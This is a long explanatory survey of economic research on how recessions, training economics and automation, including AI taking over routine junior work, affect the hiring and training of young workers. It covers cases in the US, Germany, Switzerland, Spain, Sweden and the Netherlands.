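A five-point rise in state unemployment is associated with a drop in young workers' monthly hiring rate of 1.7 percentage points from 7.7%, or about 22%. For people with more than ten years' potential experience, the drop is at most 0.18 points from 2.6%, or about 7%. An appendix to the paper gives young workers' average hiring rate as 5.9%, which would make their drop about 29%.

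These figures come from the raw data. Forsythe then compared states within the same month and adjusted for sex, race and education. In this comparison, a five-point rise in unemployment cuts young workers' hiring rate by about 1.3 points and slightly raises experienced workers' rate. The increase for experienced workers fits cyclical upgrading better than the investment argument, which on its own would predict less hiring of both groups. However, the increase comes from comparing states, and experienced workers' hiring does fall slightly in national recessions.

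Higher unemployment reduces hiring most for people who have just left education. For those with less than a year of potential experience, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the monthly hiring rate by about half a percentage point. The effect weakens with each further year and disappears by about the ninth.

Young people without a degree face a clear drop in hiring for nine years after leaving education. Graduates face a much smaller drop, which is clear only in the first two years. This difference would make sense if employers regard education as a partial substitute for experience.

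### Could the jobs or the applicants explain it?

When unemployment rises, new recruits are more experienced on average, mostly because of a shift within the same kinds of job rather than because industries that employ many young people, such as restaurants, stop recruiting. Forsythe found that the average potential experience of new recruits rises by about 1.7 months for each percentage-point increase in unemployment. When recruits were compared only within the same detailed occupations and industries, of which there were 508 and 261, the rise was still about 1.5 months.

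Another possibility is that young people stop looking for work, perhaps because they go back to university. Forsythe found little sign of this:

- Unemployed young people increased the number of ways they searched for a job at least as much as older people did.
- The results barely changed when the sample included only unemployed people who could start work within a week.
- They barely changed either when it left out students from among those outside the labour force.

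Much of the difference between young and experienced workers comes from moves between employers, which become rarer for the young as unemployment rises but not for the experienced. Firms may be turning away young applicants who already have jobs, or these workers may have stopped applying elsewhere. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it collects job-search data only from people without a job.

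The preference for experience is also hard to see among the unemployed. When the unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, an unemployed young person's monthly chance of being hired falls by 1.9 points from an average of 23.5%, and an experienced person's falls by 1.5 points from an average of 19.6%. Forsythe stresses that the young lose more in absolute terms, but both falls are about 8% of the group's average. This agrees with Elsby and colleagues' finding that the chance of leaving unemployment falls by similar proportions in every group.

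Young recruits do accept lower pay when unemployment is higher. Within the same occupations and industries, each extra percentage point of unemployment is associated with starting pay that is 2.6% lower for young recruits and 1.2% lower for experienced ones. Forsythe's model predicts a larger fall for the young, whereas the classic version of cyclical upgrading predicts no fall for either group. The figures are for weekly pay, so shorter hours could account for part of the difference. These figures are also hard to reconcile with Bewley's interviews, in which employers said they were reluctant to pay recruits less than existing staff, although some of these recruits may have joined firms that always paid less.

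Forsythe found that for each extra point of unemployment, young workers' hiring rate fell by about 0.3 points more than that of experienced workers. Créchet, Cui and colleagues replicated this result, but the gap shrank to about 0.2 points when they extended the data to 2019, and to 0.11 points when they also used unemployment in metropolitan areas instead of states. The samples for small cities are noisy, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. The gap remained statistically significant throughout, so the replication supports the direction of the result more firmly than its size.

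### What employers ask for in a slack market

The company Burning Glass collected tens of millions of job adverts from about 40,000 American websites, but its data leave out 2008 and 2009.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used these adverts to compare metropolitan areas that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with those it hit lightly. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that 32% of adverts stated an experience requirement in 2007, against an average of 52% in 2010–15. About half of the increase came from adverts asking for no more than three years, a requirement that rules out few people except those near the start of their careers. The comparison between areas matters because the kinds of firm that advertised online may also have changed over this period. Adverts in hard-hit areas became about five percentage points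 more likely to require experience than adverts in lightly hit ones.

Modestino and colleagues found a similar pattern across states. Within the same detailed occupation, each extra percentage point of state unemployment raised the share of adverts asking for at least four years' experience by 0.83 percentage points. Only 8% of adverts had asked for that much in 2007. They estimate that rising unemployment accounts for nearly 60% of the increase in that share between 2007 and 2010.

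The effect was much smaller, at 0.12 points, when they followed the same job title at the same employer, so much of the 0.83 may reflect a change in which employers were advertising, or in the titles they used. But a firm can become choosier without rewriting its adverts, by picking the most experienced applicant. Forsythe points out that managers in Bewley's interviews had seen both the number and the quality of applicants rise in the recession of the early 1990s, although their firms had not changed how they recruited.

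High unemployment usually comes with weak sales, so it is hard to tell whether employers are responding to the number of applicants or to poor business prospects. Modestino and colleagues separated the two using the American troop withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought an extra 200,000 to 300,000 veterans into the labour force each year between 2009 and 2012. Strategy and politics determined the timing of the withdrawals, and the veterans tended to enter particular occupations, such as policing, aircraft maintenance and logistics. Veterans might have moved to where jobs were plentiful, so one version of the test assigned them to the state where they were born.

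Employers raised their requirements more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. A one-standard-deviation increase in veterans added between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points to the share of adverts asking for at least four years' experience. This is good evidence that employers ask for more when more people apply, even when demand for what they sell hasn't fallen.

Higher unemployment also raised requirements more in occupations with low staff turnover, as the model predicts, and in those where new recruits needed long training. Modestino and colleagues take long training as a sign that an employer is in no hurry to hire. It could equally mean that the employer saves more by hiring someone whom another firm has already trained.

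### Do the requirements come down again?

If employers raise their requirements in a recession because applicants are plentiful, they should lower them once applicants become scarce. The same three economists tested this in *Downskilling* (2016), using 82.5 million adverts from the recovery of 2010 to 2014. Each one-percentage-point fall in the local unemployment rate reduced the share of adverts asking for at least five years' experience by about 0.23 percentage points. Employers also lowered their requirements in places where the shale oil and gas boom had drawn workers away from their unrelated industries. The economists conclude that much of the rise in requirements during the recession had reversed.

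Hershbein and Kahn disagree, because in their data most of the gap between hard-hit and lightly hit areas remained at the end of 2015, when most measures of local labour markets had returned to normal. Firms that had raised their requirements more had also invested more in equipment, which suggests that the recession had pushed them to reorganise work around new technology. Hershbein and Kahn also argue that the results in *Downskilling* depend on leaving out roughly 35% of the weighted adverts and on giving every county equal weight.

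The disagreement is partly about how much of the increase in job requirements was temporary. Hershbein and Kahn accept that some employers were taking advantage of a slack job market, since requirements in certain low-skilled occupations rose early in the recovery and then fell. If the rest of the increase came from technology, a stronger economy would not by itself have reopened those jobs to beginners.

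The labor market became much tighter during the recovery from the pandemic. By early 2022 there were nearly two job openings for every unemployed American, so an employer who insisted on experience risked finding nobody. Young people's employment had fallen especially far in 2020, but it recovered unusually fast. According to *Youth Hiring and Labor Market Tightness* (Forsythe, 2022), that speed was in line with the usual relationship between youth hiring and the number of openings per unemployed person.

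Some of that rebound came from particular businesses reopening. The Economic Policy Institute's *Young adults are graduating into a more promising labor market* notes that a quarter of workers aged 16 to 24 had jobs in leisure and hospitality, where employment dropped by 41% in the spring of 2020. When restaurants reopened, they needed young staff whether or not other employers had become less choosy. Chatterji and Li, in *Recovery from the COVID-19 Recession*, found that people aged 15 to 19 recovered quickly and fully, but those aged 20 to 24 recovered slowly, with some measures still below their usual level well into 2022. The older group includes most new graduates, so the rebound is weaker evidence about first professional jobs than about casual and service jobs.

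### Where beginners also lose their jobs

In the United States, rising unemployment affects young workers' hiring much more than their risk of dismissal. Forsythe found that for each percentage point increase in a state's unemployment rate, the monthly rate of losing a job and becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points for young workers and 0.13 for experienced ones. These figures include temporary jobs that ended as well as layoffs.

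Beginners in southern Europe have often lost out in both ways, because many of them work on temporary contracts. In Spain before the 2008 crisis, nearly a third of all employees and well over half of those under 25 had such contracts. An employer who let a temporary contract expire owed about eight days' pay for each year worked, compared with 45 days' pay per year for dismissing a permanent employee without a cause that the courts accepted.

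When demand collapsed, Spanish firms stopped recruiting and could dismiss their newest staff, at a cost of almost nothing. Temporary workers accounted for most of the jobs lost in the first two years, and by 2012 more than half of young people in the labour force were unemployed. Heavy job losses in construction, which had employed many young men, also contributed.

Spain restricted temporary contracts in 2022, and far more recruits now start on permanent ones, so they are more expensive to dismiss than earlier recruits were.

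## How firms pay for training, and why entry-level posts depend on routine work

A firm that accepts a loss on its juniors expects to profit from them later as seniors, but that plan fails if they leave. In the early 1960s, the economist Gary Becker argued that it normally fails when the training provides general skills. In a competitive market, rival employers will pay a trained worker the full value the training adds, so the firm that provided it recovers nothing, whether it matches that pay or loses the worker.

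Becker concluded that firms would still teach general skills, but that workers should bear the cost, usually by accepting low pay while learning, because they collect the gain. If a beginner produces $40,000 worth of work in a year and takes up $15,000 of senior colleagues' time, the firm breaks even at a wage of $25,000 and loses nothing if the beginner then leaves. Rivals won't pay for firm-specific skills, so the firm can bear at least part of the cost of teaching those.

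Paying for training becomes difficult when it costs more than a beginner can give up in wages. Few people can work for nothing for years, and minimum wages limit how little they may earn. Borrowing is also hard because a bank can't repossess a skill, and, as the economist Luis Garicano told the research group Epoch AI, nobody can pledge themselves as collateral because slavery is illegal. An investor who bought a share of the trainee's future earnings would risk the trainee choosing to work less. Garicano could think of one exception, professional football, where a club that trains a player collects a fee when another club signs him.

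Beginners can offer work, much of it routine. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That income covers the associate's salary and training.

### Why firms pay for some general training anyway

Becker's argument implies that firms never bear the cost of general training, yet many German firms lose money on apprentices whose skills any employer in the same industry could use. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an explanation in 1998. A worker's current employer knows how good that worker is, while other employers have to guess. They suspect that people on the job market are those whose employers made no effort to keep them, so they offer lower wages. The training firm can therefore pay its good workers less than they produce and recover its training costs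 from the difference.

Acemoglu and Pischke looked for this effect among German apprentices who left their training firm for military service. Conscription takes good and bad workers alike, so other employers had no reason to suspect that these leavers were less able. The conscripts later earned more than apprentices who had stayed, as the theory predicts. This would be hard to explain if all employers could see workers' ability.

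A year later the same two economists showed that hidden ability is only one of many possible reasons for firms to pay for general training. A firm has a reason to pay whenever training raises output by more than it raises wages, a condition they called *wage compression*. Suppose training lifts a worker's yearly output from $50,000 to $62,000 and raises the pay the firm must offer from $46,000 to $52,000. The firm's yearly profit on that worker rises from $4,000 to $10,000, so training that costs $15,000 pays for itself in two and a half years. Costly job searches and union pay scales can both compress wages. A minimum wage stops beginners from paying for training through very low wages, but it also gives the firm a reason to train people whom it must pay the minimum anyway.

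The same gap between output and pay leads to too little training overall, because the next employer profits from it too. Take training that costs $40,000 and adds $50,000 to what a worker will produce over a career. Half of the addition goes to the worker in higher pay and half to whoever is the employer. If the worker has an even chance of moving soon after the training, the expected gains are:

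- $25,000 for the worker
- $12,500 for the firm that trains
- $12,500 for some future employer

The firm and the worker together would spend at most $37,500, so the training doesn't happen, although it would be worth $10,000 more than it costs. Economists call the future employer's share a *poaching externality*. Every firm would like other firms to train more but does better by leaving the training to them. In Becker's perfectly competitive market, the externality disappears because the worker would receive the whole $50,000 and be willing to pay for the training.

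In 2011, Muehlemann and Wolter found that Swiss firms were less likely to train apprentices when many similar firms in the same area could hire them afterwards.

### Slow training as a way to keep the apprentice

A firm can also recover the cost of training by teaching slowly, even if rivals would pay a trained worker the full value of his or her output. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, model an expert with general knowledge and a novice who has neither knowledge nor money. The novice can leave at any time and keep whatever he or she has learned, so an expert who taught everything on the first day would get nothing in return. The expert therefore gives the novice enough knowledge for free to produce something, then exchanges the rest gradually for labour.

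Suppose a fully trained person produces $100,000 a year, and both sides value $100 next year at $82 today. Consider a novice who can already produce $82,000 a year. Leaving now would bring in $82,000 a year for good. Handing over one more year's output in return for the remaining knowledge would bring in nothing this year and $100,000 a year after that. At this discount rate the two are worth exactly the same, so the novice is just willing to stay. The same reasoning sets the level for each earlier year:

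| Year of training | Novice's output, all of which goes to the expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | $37,000 |
| 2 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $55,000 |
| 4 | $67,000 |
| 5 | $82,000 |
| Afterwards | $100,000, kept by the former novice |

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of output, but the novice has to start from a lower level. If *f* is a trained person's yearly output, *δ* is today's value of a dollar next year (here 0.82) and *n* is the number of years, the whole arrangement is worth this much to the expert at the outset:

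value to the expert = n × δⁿ × f

One year of training is worth $82,000, three years $165,000, five years $185,000 and six years $182,000, so the expert chooses five.

Garicano and Rayo's 2013 version gives the general solution. Ignoring rounding to whole years, the best training length *n* is 1/|ln *δ*|, where *δ* is the yearly discount factor. This makes *δⁿ* equal to 1/*e*, so the expert starts the novice at about 37% of a trained person's output, however patient the two are. The value of what the novice knows then grows at the rate of interest until nothing is left to teach.

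Learning takes no time in this model, so all five years of the apprenticeship are delay that benefits the expert. More patient people have longer apprenticeships because a patient novice will work longer for the same promise. The delay is wasteful because the novice could have been producing $100,000 from the first year.

Real trainees are usually paid something and need time to learn a profession. *Working to Learn*, by Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, includes both features in its model. The trainee first learns as fast as possible on a constant wage, then learns more slowly than necessary while pay rises. The paper compares this with doctoral students, who get much of their teaching in the first years and later have to work as research and teaching assistants. The slow phase occurs even when the trainee has a lot of bargaining power.

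Another extension of the model, Fudenberg and Rayo's *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (2019), explains why so much of the work is dull. It lets the apprentice do some tasks that need no knowledge. An expert who teaches slowly has an unskilled helper for a long time, and the helper can compensate the expert only with long hours of menial work. In Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018), Rayo argues that this explanation fits better than the idea that firms are testing recruits, because a firm looking for the most talented would give them difficult work. Rayo also argues that regulators' limits on hours work better alongside limits on the length of training. When the body that accredits American medical training limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week in 2003, it gave hospitals a reason to make residencies longer.

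### What happens when AI does the routine work

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) considers how AI affects this bargain. AI has two opposing effects, which Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes as a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

The floor is the skill level a junior needs to be useful. If software can review the contracts, a junior who can only review contracts has no useful work to offer in exchange for training. In Rayo's words, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". The ceiling is what a fully trained person can produce, and AI may raise it by helping experts work faster or handle more clients. A higher ceiling gives the senior more to teach and makes the junior's later years of training more profitable.

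Garicano and Rayo compare the two in what they call the *expertise leverage ratio*:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

Their main result is that if the ratio is above *e*, training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI, and the training lasts a fixed time. If the ratio is below *e*, seniors have less knowledge left to sell and training gets shorter. Further advances in AI may then end it altogether.

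The threshold *e* comes from the original model, in which the expert wants the novice to start at 1/*e* of a trained person's output. When the ratio is above *e*, the floor lies below that starting point and doesn't affect the length of training. The expert's profit is a fixed multiple of trained output, so AI either raises it or leaves it unchanged. When the ratio is below *e*, the floor is above the expert's preferred starting point. The novice then has to start closer to a trained person's output, which leaves the expert fewer years to collect payment. The 2013 version had already covered novices who arrive with more than 1/*e* of a trained person's output. The expert gives them no knowledge at the start, and the value of their knowledge still grows at the rate of interest, but from a higher level.

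The table applies this to the earlier example, again counting $100 next year as worth $82 today. The AI figures are invented, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Trained worker's yearly output | Floor set by AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | none | – | 5 | 185 |
| High ceiling, low floor | 150 | 40 | 3.75 | 5 | 278 |
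| High ceiling, higher floor | 150 | 75 | 2 | 3 | 248 |
| Slightly higher ceiling, very high floor | 120 | 96 | 1.25 | 1 | 98 |

With a ratio of 3.75, the senior starts the junior at $56,000 of yearly output, well above the floor of $40,000. Training still takes five years, and the senior gains 50% more. With a ratio of 1.25, the junior must start at about $98,000 and has nothing left to learn after a year. If recruiting a junior and bringing them up to the starting level costs $120,000, the senior would have hired one before AI but won't now. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that a low ratio is most dangerous where onboarding is expensive.

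A ratio above *e* guarantees that training is profitable, but training can also be profitable at a lower ratio. At a ratio of 2, for example, the senior still earns more than before AI, because the higher ceiling outweighs the two lost years.

These calculations also attribute everything the junior produces to the senior. If a law firm can get the basic work from software without hiring anyone, it would count only what the junior adds beyond that, which is much less in the first years.

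Garicano and Rayo have changed their definition of the ratio. An earlier version of their paper, subtitled *A Theory of Apprenticeship Viability*, divided the value of a graduate who uses AI by the value of what AI produces alone. The newer version, subtitled *A Theory of Career Viability*, divides it by the output of the novice who can just beat AI. The change matters if that novice, working with AI, produces much more than AI alone. With the graduate at $150,000, AI alone at $40,000 and the novice at $60,000, the old ratio is 3.75 and the new one is 2.5, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold.

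Nobody has measured the ratio for a real profession. Garicano told Epoch AI that their paper was theoretical and that they were inviting others to estimate the ratio. He agreed with his interviewer that an estimate might be out of date within three years.

The model also assumes that AI takes over work in the order people learn it, starting with the easiest, but AI often does hard tasks well and easy ones badly. Garicano defends the assumption by arguing that somebody must catch AI's mistakes, and that this takes more knowledge than AI has. If beginners could catch those mistakes, they would still have work to sell.

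In the model, routine work pays for training, but beginners may also learn from it. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a set of interviews with software engineers, two senior engineers credited their growth to menial early tasks, though one had also tried to do more than he was assigned. The other said that AI tools had since taken over those tasks at his start-up with no measurable loss of productivity. A subsidy could replace routine work as a way to pay for training, but if beginners also learn from that work, firms have to find them other practice.

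Garicano suggests that firms could hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review what AI produces. Firms could also give juniors real work to do without AI, which *The Capability Transfer* (2026) tests in a simulated firm. When the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot cover, to do unaided, their average skill in 2035 is 0.48 instead of 0.39 on the model's scale, but 4% of the firm's work falls short on quality every year. The cost of training used to be hidden in work that clients paid for, whereas in the simulation training makes some of the firm's work worse.

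Law firms bill for juniors' time, so they are an obvious place to look for the effect. According to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), a report on the legal market in 2025 found that firms had slowed associate hiring or cut summer programmes. That fits the model, but falling demand for billable hours would also reduce junior hiring, even if training were free.

### Apprenticeships that pay for themselves and those that don't

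Switzerland and Germany have better data than most countries on what training costs firms. Both run large apprenticeship systems in which teenagers and young adults split their week between a firm and a vocational school, usually for three or four years. Researchers in both countries have repeatedly asked firms what they spend on apprentices' wages, instructors' time and materials, and what it would have cost to pay someone else to do the apprentices' work.

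Dionisius, Muehlemann and colleagues compared apprenticeships in Switzerland and Germany in a 2009 paper, using surveys that covered the year 2000. By the end of a three-year apprenticeship, the average Swiss firm had made a net gain of about €2,700, while the average German firm had made a net loss of about €23,000.

Swiss apprentices spent more days at the workplace and more of that time on work the firm could sell, while German apprentices did more practice exercises. Swiss apprentices were also paid less, relative to skilled workers, than German apprentices were. The Swiss system is therefore close to Becker's arrangement, in which trainees cover the cost of their own training and the firm doesn't need to keep them afterwards to recover its money. Only about a third of Swiss apprentices are still with the same firm a year after they finish.

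German firms depend on recovering part of the cost of an apprenticeship after it ends. The country's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training put the average gross cost of an apprentice at €20,855 a year in 2017/18, and the value of the apprentice's work at €14,377. The net cost to the firm was therefore €6,478 a year, or about €19,400 over three years. Hiring a skilled worker from outside cost German firms more than €10,000 on average, so a firm that keeps its apprentice recovers about half of the net cost at once. The rest has to come from the gap between output and pay that Acemoglu and Pischke described, or from avoiding vacancies in skilled posts. Strong dismissal protection and low turnover give German firms more time to recover it.

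In both countries, individual firms differ widely from the average. Wolter, Mühlemann and Schweri estimated in 2006 that most Swiss firms without apprentices would have lost money by training them, mainly because they had too little useful work for an apprentice to do. If software takes over the simpler tasks, more Swiss firms would lose money on apprentices for the same reason, and German firms would have larger losses to recover later.

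### Training places in a recession

Giorgio Brunello reviewed the rather thin evidence in 2009 and found that the number of apprentices per employee falls in recessions, while workplace training in general tends to become more common. Staff with less to do can attend a course without delaying orders, whereas an apprentice is an extra person on the payroll when firms are short of both orders and cash.

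In Switzerland, the business cycle has only a small effect on apprenticeships. Muehlemann, Wolter and Wüest (2009) followed the cantons from 1988 to 2004 and found that a weaker economy reduced the number of new apprenticeships by a small but statistically significant amount. The number of teenagers leaving school mattered far more. Lüthi and Wolter (2020) reached a similar conclusion with more recent data.

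This is partly because an apprentice who starts in a recession will usually qualify after it has ended, when skilled workers are scarce again. Firms also tend to sign contracts months in advance. And an apprentice whose work covers what the firm spends on them is a cheap source of labour for a firm that has become reluctant to hire skilled staff. Ordinary junior posts have little of this protection, so the Swiss results can't be applied to graduate recruitment in the United States.

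A sudden shock can still reduce training sharply. In Germany, the number of new training contracts fell by 11% in 2020, from about 525,000 to 467,500. Employers caused only some of the fall, because the number of registered applicants also dropped by about 8%, partly because schools had cancelled careers events and work placements.

### Paying firms to take on beginners

If firms train too little because others benefit from the training, the textbook answer is a subsidy, but it is hard to avoid subsidising training places that firms would have offered anyway.

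Germany introduced a training premium in the summer of 2020 for small and medium-sized firms that the pandemic had hit hard. A firm that took on its usual number of new apprentices received €2,000 for each, and €3,000 for each one above that number. The government doubled both amounts the following year. The original €2,000 covered only about a tenth of the average net cost of an apprenticeship, so it could change the decision only for firms that were already close to breaking even on training.

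The design also made it expensive to save each place. If 100 apprentices qualify for €2,000 each and ten of them would otherwise have had no place, the government spends €20,000 for each place it saves. New contracts rose by only about 1% in 2021 and remained about 10% below their 2019 level, though these totals can't show how many places would have disappeared without the premium.

In earlier Swiss research, Muehlemann and colleagues found in 2007 that the cost of an apprentice affected whether a firm trained at all, but not how many apprentices it took once it did. Payments to firms that have never trained apprentices, or have stopped, should therefore achieve more than payments to firms that already train them.

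Sweden tried a much larger and simpler measure. Between 2007 and 2009 it cut the payroll tax that employers pay on workers aged up to about 26 from roughly 31% of wages to 15%, and it kept the lower rate until 2015. Employers did not have to provide training in return. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) compared young people just under the age limit with those just over it. The tax cut raised the share of young people in work by two to three percentage points, with larger gains where youth unemployment had been high. Young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to slightly older workers' pay, so employers kept the saving at first. Firms with many young workers then expanded and raised pay for staff of all ages.

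The tax cut raised employment among young people mainly by reducing the number who left or lost their jobs, and less by increasing hiring. A firm that has stopped recruiting gets no benefit from a lower tax on beginners it doesn't employ, unless the saving is large enough to lead it to hire again.

The tax cut was also costly, because it applied to every young worker and most of them would have had jobs anyway. Egebark and Kaunitz studied the first stage of the reform and estimated that each additional job cost the state more than four times as much as hiring someone directly at the average wage. That estimate covers only the early effect. In a 2021 follow-up, Saez, Schoefer and Seim found that people who had benefited were still more likely to be in work after they passed the age limit, and that youth employment stayed higher after the government abolished the tax cut.

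## Automation before generative AI: occupations that shrank by not recruiting

Machines and software were taking over routine work long before generative AI. In many of the occupations they affected, employers recruited fewer beginners, and the existing workers, or *incumbents*, grew older in their jobs. Incumbents sometimes lost out too, though studies from Germany, the Netherlands and the United States differ on how much.

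### Why a shrinking occupation grows older

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 people, with 25 at each age from 25 to 64. Each year 25 people retire and 25 beginners replace them. If employers recruit nobody for ten years, the occupation shrinks to 750 without any dismissals, and its average age rises from 44.5 to 49.5. If employers instead dismissed a quarter of the people at every age and recruited a quarter fewer beginners each year, the occupation would shrink just as much, but its average age would stay at 44.5.

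Workers' choices add to the ageing, because experience is often worth most in the occupation where people gained it. Suppose a declining trade pays experienced people $50,000 a year and a growing one pays them $60,000. Both pay beginners $35,000, and both take five years to learn. A school leaver gives up nothing by choosing the growing trade. An experienced worker who switches loses $15,000 a year for five years and then gains $10,000 a year. The move takes twelve and a half years to pay off, so it makes sense at 40 but not at 55.

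Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is “Getting Old”*, used this pattern to trace the decline of occupations through the age of their workers. Their data span 1980 to 2005 and 330 occupations, covering all American employment. The average age of workers rose by 3.3 years over that period as the baby boomers grew older. In an occupation whose share of total employment fell by one percentage point, the average age rose by a further 0.78 years and the proportion of workers under 30 fell by a further 2.7 points. One percentage point is a large fall, since the average occupation held only 0.3% of all jobs.

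Occupations with many routine tasks, such as clerical and accounting work, also aged faster. Those that were one standard deviation more routine than average in 1980 aged by an extra 0.55 years, and most of that difference remained after Autor and Dorn allowed for how much each occupation had shrunk.

An ageing workforce is a sign that an occupation is declining, but it doesn't show why the occupation has fewer young workers. Employers may have turned beginners away, or beginners may have seen better prospects elsewhere. Some may also have joined and soon left.

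Young people's chances of finding better work depended on their education. Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets and found that where routine jobs had been common, young workers with at least a year of college shifted mostly into better-paid non-routine work, such as professional and technical jobs. Older workers with the same education shifted mostly into low-paid non-routine work, and so did people of all ages who had not been to college.

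Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, model how workers move into the work that a new technology favours. The economy adjusts quickly if that work needs skills similar to those used elsewhere, because existing workers can switch to it. If the skills are very different, most existing workers stay where they are, and adjustment is slower because it depends on new generations training for the work.

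The difference in speed can be large. Suppose an occupation needs to grow from 20% of the workforce to 30%, and 2.5% of all workers retire each year and are replaced by beginners. If the share of beginners who choose the growing occupation rises from a fifth to half, and no existing workers switch, the change takes about 13 years. If a further 1% of the workforce can switch into it each year, it takes less than six.

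An earlier version of the paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, reports that recent innovations favouring cognitive work affected the occupations and training of younger generations strongly but those of older generations weakly.

### German factories kept their workers and took on fewer beginners

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) stud、ied how industrial robots affected employment in 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. It used social security records, which follow nearly all private-sector employees from job to job.

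Nobody had counted the robots in each region, so the economists estimated them. They took the national increase in robots per worker in each industry and applied it to the industries each region had in 1994. A region with many car workers counts as highly exposed because carmakers installed by far the most robots. German demand for cars could have affected both robots and jobs, so they also used robot adoption in seven other European countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

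Robots had almost no effect on a region's total employment, because growth in services offset the loss of manufacturing jobs. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced manufacturing employment in 2014 by about 0.47% of its 1994 level. The average region gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, which would have eliminated about 2% of its manufacturing jobs over 20 years.

The table shows which groups account for that loss.

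| Group | Effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on the group's manufacturing jobs in 2014, as % of 1994 manufacturing employment |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers still at the same plant | +0.17 |
| Manufacturing workers who had moved to another plant | −0.25 |
| People who started their careers after 1994 | −0.25 |
| People who in 1994 were out of work, in another sector or in another region | −0.14 |
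| Total | −0.47 |

Incumbents became more likely to stay at their plant, but those who left were less likely to find another manufacturing job. Incumbents lost 0.08% from these two effects combined, and new entrants lost about three times as much. The entrants include everyone who started work between 1995 and 2014, so some had nearly 20 years' experience by the end of that period.

Dauth and colleagues also calculated more cautious margins of error, which allow for the tendency of regions with similar industries to do well or badly together. With these margins, the loss for entrants is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the increase in people staying at their plant is. The study is therefore stronger evidence that factories kept their existing workers than that they did so by hiring fewer beginners.

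About three quarters of the increase in workers staying at their plant came from people who had changed occupation there, usually to a better-paid one. Robots took over their old tasks, but the plant had other work for them. Workers who had to leave their plant typically lost earnings and did not easily make up the loss.

Many young people who might have joined a factory started in services instead. The estimated gain for entrants there was larger than their loss in manufacturing, though it is also imprecise. In a region with average exposure, robots also raised the share of workers under 30 with a university degree by about half a percentage point and lowered the share with an apprenticeship by about 0.4 points. It is unclear from these figures whether factories offered fewer apprenticeships or young people wanted fewer.

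### Dutch workers left firms that automated

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) found in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* that automation made experienced workers in the Netherlands more likely to leave their employer. They used a survey of firms' spending on outside automation services, which include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service as well as robots.

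Firms tend to make such investments in bursts. The economists looked for years in which a firm's automation costs, relative to its other costs, were at least three times their usual level. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 10,422 had at least one such year between 2000 and 2016. The economists used differences in when these bursts occurred to estimate what happened to people who had already worked at the firm for at least three years.

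Over the next five years, these workers lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings, according to the published version of the study. Someone on €40,000 a year would lose €3,600 in total. The loss came from days out of work, and daily pay for those in work did not clearly fall. Benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings. Older workers also became more likely to retire early.

The losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms, and Bessen and colleagues found no losses when firms invested in computers. *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the paper, noted that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and more gradually.

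The Dutch study left out recent recruits and did not count the openings beginners lost, so it can't show whether incumbents or beginners lost more. *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), by the same economists, found that automating firms grew faster than other firms overall, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they invested. Hiring may therefore have slowed as incumbents left.

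Automation made German incumbents more likely to stay at their workplace but Dutch incumbents more likely to leave. This remaining conflict between the results may be partly because the studies measured different things. The German study compared regions by how many robots they probably had, mostly in manufacturing. The Dutch study followed the staff of firms that had spent money on automation, in industries from construction to retail.

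### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Most operators were young white women born in the United States, and about 4% of working women in that group had the job in 1920. Staff turnover reached 40% a year, so perhaps one in seven women in that group born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

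AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began replacing local operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches in the late 1910s. Preparing each exchange took two or three years, but the final changeover took only minutes.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated these changeovers using AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper reports. They used the censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 smaller cities that switched to dial with about 2,600 that had not yet switched. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, which the comparison takes into account, but the timing was also partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

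After a city switched to dial service, its number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%. The work that remained, such as long-distance and emergency calls, needed people with more experience. Young white American-born women made up 72% of operators in the telephone industry in 1910 but 28% in 1940. During the 1930s their number fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of other operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000.

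Many existing operators lost their jobs, although these national totals suggest that the occupation stopped taking beginners and kept its older workers. Feigenbaum and Gross followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees on a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, both in cities that switched and in cities that did not.

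Operators whose city switched were eight percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, about a third below the usual rate. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who were still working were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

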